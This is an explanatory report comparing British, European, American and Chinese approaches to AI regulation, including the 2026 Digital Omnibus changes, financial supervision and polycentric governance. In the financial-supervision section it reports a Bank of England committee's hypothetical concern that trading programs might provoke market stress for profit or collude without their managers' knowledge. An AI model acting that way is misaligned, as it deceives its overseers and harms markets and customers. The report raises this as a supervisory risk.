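In 2023 the British government published five principles for AI: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them through the laws they already enforce, and did not create a new AI regulator or a legal duty to follow the principles. The medical regulator can therefore interpret "transparency" differently from the financial one, which is sensible because a radiologist and a bank customer need different explanations.

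Hiring tools are again a test for sector regulation, because Britain has no hiring regulator. However, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law in every sector, and in 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations.

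An existing regulator found serious faults without an AI law, which is good evidence for the British approach. But the companies had agreed to the audits, and because the regulator was looking at data protection, it did not establish how often employers using the same tool reject the same person. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that recruitment, policing and parts of government have no regulator that oversees all the relevant uses.

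### The European fight over regulated products

The AI Act bans a few practices and lets most AI systems operate with few duties. High-risk systems fall between these two groups. A system can be high-risk because it has a listed use, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device.

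Products in the second group face two sets of rules. A company that makes surgical robots must satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law, which has its own risk assessments and outside inspectors. Many manufacturers questioned why both should apply.

The main purpose of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the EU AI Act, was to postpone the high-risk duties, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, explains that the European Parliament also wanted to exempt all twelve groups of regulated products. Parliament argued that these products were already heavily regulated and that a second layer of oversight would add cost and duplicate work. Under this proposal, the Commission would instead add AI requirements to each product law later.

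Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, describes several objections:

- Different product laws might end up with inconsistent AI rules.
- The bodies that write technical standards were already struggling to finish one set and would have to start on others.
- Until the Commission updated a product law, nobody would know which AI requirements applied to that product.

Even Parliament's lead negotiator, Michael McNamara, told Joana Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that moving AI rules into product laws could delay the standards and amount to deregulation. Another member, Sergey Lagodinsky, said the product laws had no AI-specific safeguards and that a company working in several sectors would face different requirements in each.

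Caroli gave the example of a doll whose chatbot tells a child to do something harmful. She said nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until toy safety law had AI rules. This seems too strong, because the EU's revised product liability rules cover software, so an injured child's family might be able to claim compensation. But compensation comes after the injury, so her point about prevention still holds.

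The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported the manufacturers, and France and Italy later joined him. The first attempt at a deal failed, but on 7 May 2026 the negotiators agreed to remove machinery from the Act and keep the other eleven groups in it. Parliament approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

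### What machinery law must now contain

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the adopted text, calls the change for machinery a move "to a sectoral approach". It does not simply release machine makers from the AI rules:

1. The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery.
2. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.
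3. The new requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the Act's and apply by 2 August 2028.
4. Until machinery has standards of its own for high-risk AI, a maker can follow the AI Act's standards and benefit from a legal presumption that it complies.

Parliament or the member states can block the Commission's new requirements within two months.

This ties machinery more closely to the AI Act than it ties aviation, which has been outside the high-risk duties from the start. When the Commission writes aviation rules, it only has to take the Act's requirements "into account". European arrangements therefore range from direct regulation under the Act, as with hiring tools, to almost complete control by a sector regulator, as with aircraft.

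The legislators also provided a way to reduce duplication in the other eleven groups without removing them. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection, without lowering the overall level of protection. This approach compares the laws one duty at a time, which seems better than asking whether a whole sector is "already regulated". For example, medical device law might cover risk management thoroughly but cover bias in training data much less.

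### Objections from trade unions and from critics of overregulation

The European Trade Union Confederation thinks the machinery deal puts workers at risk. Writing in Social Europe, it imagines a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but afterwards there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the program was at fault. The confederation says the AI Act would have addressed such failures, but the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent duties yet and nobody knows how complete the replacements will be.

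Some of this concern is misdirected. Even if machinery had stayed in the Act, its high-risk duties would not have started until 2 August 2028, because the postponement affects all twelve groups. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning.

The confederation has a stronger case that some protections may be lost. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, also says that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The list of rules that machinery law must reflect omits the AI Act's duties on organisations that use high-risk AI. One of those duties requires employers to inform workers before introducing such a system. Without it, a forklift driver would have to rely on labour law for that notice.

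The confederation also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude the forklift's brake. The adopted definition excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but it includes anything meant to prevent injury and anything whose failure would endanger people. The brake should qualify because it is meant to prevent injury. A maker might call a similar product "driver assistance" and argue that a failure leaves the driver no worse off than having no system at all, but a failure could endanger drivers who have come to rely on it.

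Critics of overregulation were disappointed for the opposite reason. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, had already argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU mainly gave itself more time. Caroli agrees that the core requirements are substantially the same, but considers the outcome reasonably balanced. They seem to agree on what the law now does but disagree about whether the original duties were worthwhile.

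### Systems that may never have to comply

Duties for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Those figures understate the importance of the delay, because the Act applies to older systems only if their makers significantly change the design. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Caroli told Joana Soares that a hiring system already on the market in December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely.

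Because software makers usually update their products, many of these products will probably come under the Act eventually. But the rule gives makers a reason to avoid large changes. Suppose a company discovers in 2028 that its hiring tool treats gaps in employment unfairly, and that the best remedy is a new design. The new design would trigger the full set of duties, while a small adjustment that removes half of the unfairness might not.

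### What nobody can measure yet

The Act's high-risk duties, which cover the products it was mainly written to control, do not yet apply, so there is no evidence of whether they reduce injuries or discrimination. Companies may have changed their behaviour in anticipation, but it would be hard to separate those changes from the effects of lawsuits, customers' demands and ordinary improvements.

The American and British approaches have a longer record, including device recalls and investigations of driverless cars. Sector regulators caught some faults late, but the record can't show that a general law would have caught them sooner.

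The history of the Omnibus provides some evidence about how hard general AI laws are to run. The adopted text attributes the European delay to late standards and the slow setup of national authorities. A general law still needs experts in each field to turn "appropriate accuracy" into one number for mammograms and another for lifts, although governments sometimes defend such a law as a remedy for overstretched sector regulators.

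Britain has the same shortage. In 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators deal with AI. An equal split among the 19 regulators it wrote to in 2026 would give each about £530,000, enough for a handful of specialists. A parliamentary committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

The costs of duplication are just as uncertain. In the United States, the complaint is about overlapping state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that overriding such laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumed would follow. The estimate gives little indication of how much time companies spend on repeated paperwork.

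### Gaps that a general law leaves open

A general law can still leave gaps between systems. For example, a chain might run from a retinal program to a booking program to an insurer's software. In Europe, the retinal program is a regulated medical device and will be classed as high-risk, but the booking program probably won't be. The insurer's software may be, depending on what it decides. If the booking program loses referrals, an inspector who examines only the high-risk systems will find nothing wrong.

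The Omnibus does help with products built on general models. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the product's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. Authorities will be able to fine suppliers that break this rule. The makers of a hospital's product and a recruiter's product could then each get the facts they need about a model they both use. Regulators would still have to compare the two products to discover any weakness they share.

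The new rules on bias have a similar limit. Any organisation that makes or uses AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. It may not pass that data to other parties. This protects privacy, but it means ten employers can't simply pool their records to find out whether they all reject the same disabled applicants.

The same law that moved machinery towards sector regulation also centralised some supervision. It gives the EU's AI Office exclusive powers over certain systems, including those built into the largest online platforms. This division seems reasonable, because national inspectors know machinery, while a platform used in 27 countries would otherwise have a separate inspector in each.

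### Tools that several regulators can share

In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, compared the European law with China's separate rules for particular kinds of algorithm. It concluded that neither approach could work alone. A general law can't set meaningful requirements for every use, while separate rules are expensive to follow and may leave each agency solving the same problems again.

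China has separate rules for different uses of AI, but they share a registry. The rules on recommendation algorithms created it, and the rules on synthetic media reused it. Developers must file information such as the sources of their training data and possible security risks. The recommendation rules also address price discrimination and excessive workloads for delivery drivers, which would have little relevance to software that generates pictures.

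A registry could help with correlated failures if each entry named the underlying model. If a model proved faulty, a regulator could search for every product that contained it, without having to approve any of them. But Carnegie warns that Chinese officials also use these rules to control information, and that vague requirements give them wide power over companies. A country that copied the registry could leave those parts out.

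Shared incident reports would help regulators discover the fault. Suppose a medical regulator, a bank regulator and an employment regulator each receive three odd complaints in a month. None of them would investigate so few, but if all nine complaints named the same version of the same model, somebody who read them together probably would. Crash reports for driverless cars and accident investigations in aviation already allow this kind of comparison within a sector. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025, which would make comparison across sectors easier.

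Regulators can also share expertise. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would write the Commerce Department's AI standards centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for it until 2029. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the centre would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines. It could test a general model once instead of leaving a dozen agencies to test it separately. In Britain, the competition, data protection, financial and communications regulators already share knowledge through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but the forum cannot make any of them act.

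### How financial supervisors watch joint behaviour

Finance has gone further than other sectors in separating the supervision of individual firms from that of the whole system. Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound. A bank may be sensible to protect itself by selling risky assets when prices fall, but if every bank does so, they drive prices down further and weaken one another.

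The same can happen with trading programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten funds each use a program that sells when a price falls by 3%, and that each fund's selling lowers the price by another 1%. Tested alone, each program would seem to limit losses sensibly. But when bad news lowers the price by 3%, all ten sell, and the price falls by about another 10%.

Britain gave the job of looking for such effects to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Other supervisors examine individual firms, and the committee can direct or advise them. The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, which it completed in 2024, shows how an overseer can study joint behaviour:

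1. The Bank gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same imaginary market shock.
2. Each firm reported what it would do, such as sell assets or ask for loans.
3. The Bank worked out the combined effect of these actions and told the firms how conditions had changed.
4. The firms responded again.

Some funds had expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them in such a crisis. Each firm's plan might have looked reasonable to its own supervisor. The fault was in what the funds assumed about the banks, much like the insulin program's assumption about the age of its readings, and the Bank could find it because it had answers from both sides. A road regulator could run a similar exercise with several robotaxi fleets and a hypothetical power cut.

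In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the committee warned that many firms might misjudge the same risks if they relied on the same few models, and that trading programs might behave alike in a crisis. It also considered that programs could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, or collude without their managers' knowledge. It did not claim to have observed any of these problems. A survey published by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in 2024 found that 75% of responding financial firms already used AI, and that outside suppliers provided about a third of the uses.

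The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, has similar concerns. In a November 2024 report, it listed dependence on a few suppliers and market participants behaving alike among the main risks. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. It proposed indicators they could use, including some for reliance on particular suppliers.

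A sector can therefore have a regulator that still lacks the information it needs. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and asked for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks. The committee also complained that the Treasury had not designated any technology suppliers under a law that lets financial regulators supervise critical ones. EU authorities had designated 19 under their own law two months earlier.

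This model would be hard to copy in other sectors. Supervisors can demand data from financial firms and make them take part in exercises because those firms need licences, whereas shopkeepers can use a pricing program without one.

### When many centres can govern together

In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren wrote about how several independent authorities can govern the same people, as in American cities where separate bodies ran the police, water and schools. They called this arrangement polycentric, meaning that it has many centres of decision. They argued that the authorities work as a system if they take one another into account, make agreements, and can turn to some central means of settling conflicts.

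AI regulators meet these conditions only in part. They can sign agreements to share information, and courts can settle some of their disputes. Taking one another into account is harder, because a medical regulator may not know that a bank regulator has found a fault in a model that products in both sectors use. Registries and shared incident reports would give regulators this information.

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested some of these ideas on American police forces. They found that small and medium-sized forces generally patrolled at least as well as large ones, but that services such as crime laboratories suited a larger scale. By analogy, a hospital regulator might be the best judge of a retinal program but rely on a national laboratory to test the general model inside another product. Police work differs greatly from AI regulation, so these findings are a reason to try the arrangement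 but don't prove that it would succeed.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she examined communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation for generations without a central ruler. The ones that lasted tended to share eight features:

- It was clear who could use the resource and where its boundaries lay.
- The rules suited local conditions.
- Most people affected by the rules could help to change them.
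- People who answered to the users monitored the resource and its use.
- Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences.
- There were quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Governments respected the community's right to organise itself.
- In large systems, local groups formed part of larger ones.

Several of these were missing in the cases where AI went wrong. The Austin school district suffered from Waymo's mistakes but could not change the rules for Waymo's cars. San Francisco had to ask for information about robotaxis that the company kept confidential. Derek Mobley's dispute with Workday has lasted more than three years.

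Ostrom's villagers also had a reason to enforce their rules on one another, because overfishing reduced their own catches. Many users of AI lack this incentive. For example, petrol stations whose programs keep prices high gain at their customers' expense, and more cooperation among the stations would make this worse. The customers, or a competition authority acting for them, therefore have to be one of the centres of governance.
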